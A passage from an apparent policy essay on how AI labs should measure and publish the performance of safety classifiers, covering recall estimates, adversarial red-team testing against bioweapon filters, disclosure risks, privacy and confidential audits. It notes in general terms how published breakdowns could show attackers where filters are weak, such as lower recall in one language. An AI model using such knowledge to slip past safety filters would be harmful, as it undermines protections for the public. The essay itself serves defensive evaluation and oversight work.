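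The number of valid reports also shows how informative the proactive detection rate is. Here, people outside the lab reported only 600 of the 13,500 violations that the filter missed, or about 4%. For private conversations in which nobody has a reason to complain, the number of reports could be close to zero, and the proactive rate would then be so uninformative that the lab might as well omit it.

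### Rare and catastrophic harms

The same table would be nearly useless for biological weapons. Suppose that reviewers label 150,000 of the 90 million screened conversations and find no serious attempt to build such a weapon. At 95% confidence, there could still be as many as 1,800 attempts among the 90 million. If the lab reported "no known cases", readers couldn't tell whether nobody had tried or the lab had missed everyone who did.

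Labs should still publish coverage and the false positive rate for these harms, because harmless biology questions are common enough to measure. But for the filter's ability to stop an attack, they have to rely mainly on people who try to beat it. A result such as "testers found no way through" means little unless the lab also states how hard they tried:

- how many testers there were, and how much they knew about biology and about getting past filters
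- how many hours they spent, and how much computing power they used
- whether the lab banned their accounts after suspicious requests, as it would with real attackers
- what counted as a success, decided before the test began
- whether they tested the same version that the public uses

Labs should report how long testers spent trying to get past a filter, because a filter that was beaten once can have better evidence behind it than one that was never beaten. Suppose one lab reports that its testers found no way through in 10 hours, and another reports that equally skilled testers found one way through in 1,000 hours. If successes come at a constant average rate, then at 95% confidence the first result rules out only successes more frequent than one every 3.3 hours, while the second rules out any more frequent than about one every 210 hours.

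Assuming a constant rate is too simple, because attackers learn from each other and one success can lead to many more. The lab should therefore also report whether a successful method worked on other dangerous questions, how quickly the lab fixed the problem, and whether the same testers could still bypass the classifier afterwards.

Many harms fall between scams and biological weapons in frequency. Planning for a violent attack, for example, may be common enough for a lab to find cases but too rare for it to estimate recall well. Here it makes sense to publish both adversarial test results and a recall estimate, with a wide interval to show how uncertain the estimate is. A lab could decide which to emphasise by asking how many violations it would expect to find in the largest sample it could label. If it would expect fewer than about ten, the adversarial tests should come first.

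### Objections to publishing these figures

The reporting table doesn't include thresholds, which labs may reasonably worry would help attackers. A scammer who learns that a filter catches 70% of attempts still doesn't know how to evade it, and could learn roughly the same rate by trying a few requests. Detailed breakdowns are more dangerous. If a lab published that its recall was 85% in English and 20% in Welsh, scammers would learn that they are less likely to be caught in Welsh. ADL, which wants far more disclosure, accepts that companies can restrict access to trade secrets, personal data and details that people could use to get around moderation.

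Privacy is a harder problem. The Integrity Institute wants platforms to release a weekly random sample of at least 10,000 views of public posts, so that outsiders can check official figures. A lab can't do that with private chats. It could publish the rates without revealing anything about an individual, but a person or an automated system would still have to read a sample of chats first.

Anthropic has piloted a project that might help, called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions written by outside researchers. The first partners, who started in February 2026, included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Researchers could use a system like this to ask whether each conversation contained a request for help with a scam, and receive only the totals. But Claude might miss the same requests as Anthropic's classifiers,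 which are also Claude models, so people would still need to check some conversations.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the biggest labs. At one minute per label, the 150,000 labels in the example take 2,500 hours. At $60 an hour, they cost $150,000 a quarter for one kind of harm, or $3 million for twenty. Using a language model for most of the labelling would cut the cost a lot, as it did at Pinterest. Reviewers could also check each conversation for several harms at once. A large lab can afford this, but a startup with a few thousand customers may not be able to. The DSA already exempts most small companies from its basic reporting duty, and an AI law could do the same or let them report once a year.

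Facebook objected in 2019 that ambiguous cases would complicate accuracy measures, and this objection applies to AI labs too. A user who asks for a persuasive message written as if from a bank's fraud department might be a scammer or might be training the bank's staff.

But the lab has to decide every day whether to block such requests, so it can also report how much the doubtful ones affect recall. Suppose reviewers can't agree on 3,000 of the 31,500 conversations that the filter caught or on 6,000 of the 13,500 that it let through. Recall is 70% if the lab counts all of these as violations and 79% if it leaves them out. Publishing both numbers would be more honest than publishing neither. A gap of 40 points instead of nine would show that the lab's rule was too vague for anyone to enforce consistently.

 

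A lab that measures recall honestly can also look worse than one that doesn't. This may have happened to Facebook when its reported recall was far below TikTok's. If an AI lab published a recall of 70%, journalists and rivals could easily use the figure against it. A competitor could calculate recall from flagged conversations alone, report 99% and win the more cautious customers.

No single lab can solve this, because honest reporting puts a lab at a disadvantage until every lab uses the same method. Regulators could help a lot by adding one sentence to the EU's instructions that requires companies to estimate recall from a random sample, including content on which they took no action. Labs could also agree on a definition before the law requires one.

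Transparency raters could help too. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item, with a point, for example, for explaining how it acquires its training data. A similar index could give a point for recall only if the lab had sampled unflagged traffic to estimate it. A lab that reported 70% recall on that basis would then score higher than one that reported 99% without explaining how it got the figure.

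### What only auditors need to see

The public needs to know how well a filter works, so the lab could publish the table, its methods and any changes to its rules. It could give only auditors the details that might help people get past the filter, such as thresholds, recall for each attack technique, unfixed weaknesses and transcripts of successful attacks. Auditors would also need the labelled samples, with strict privacy protections, so that they could relabel some of the conversations and recalculate the published figures.

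Confidential reporting works only if auditors know what to look for. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found a "noticeable lack" of specific metrics and data in both the early risk assessments and the audits, with each platform and auditor largely taking its own approach. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticized the largest platforms for putting the form of reporting ahead of its substance. If AI labs gave their most important figures only to auditors under such loose rules, the public might learn only that an audit had taken place.

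An auditor should publish a short statement of which figures it recalculated, how many conversations it relabelled and how often it disagreed with the lab. It could also say whether the confidential results were consistent with the public ones. If a lab published a recall of 70% but had a recall of 20% in a language that a tenth of its users speak, the auditor could report, without naming the language, that recall varied widely between languages.

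Labs should also eventually disclose weaknesses in their filters. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. A lab could publish gaps in its filter on a similar schedule, with a longer period for the most dangerous ones. An auditor, rather than the lab, would decide whether to extend the period.
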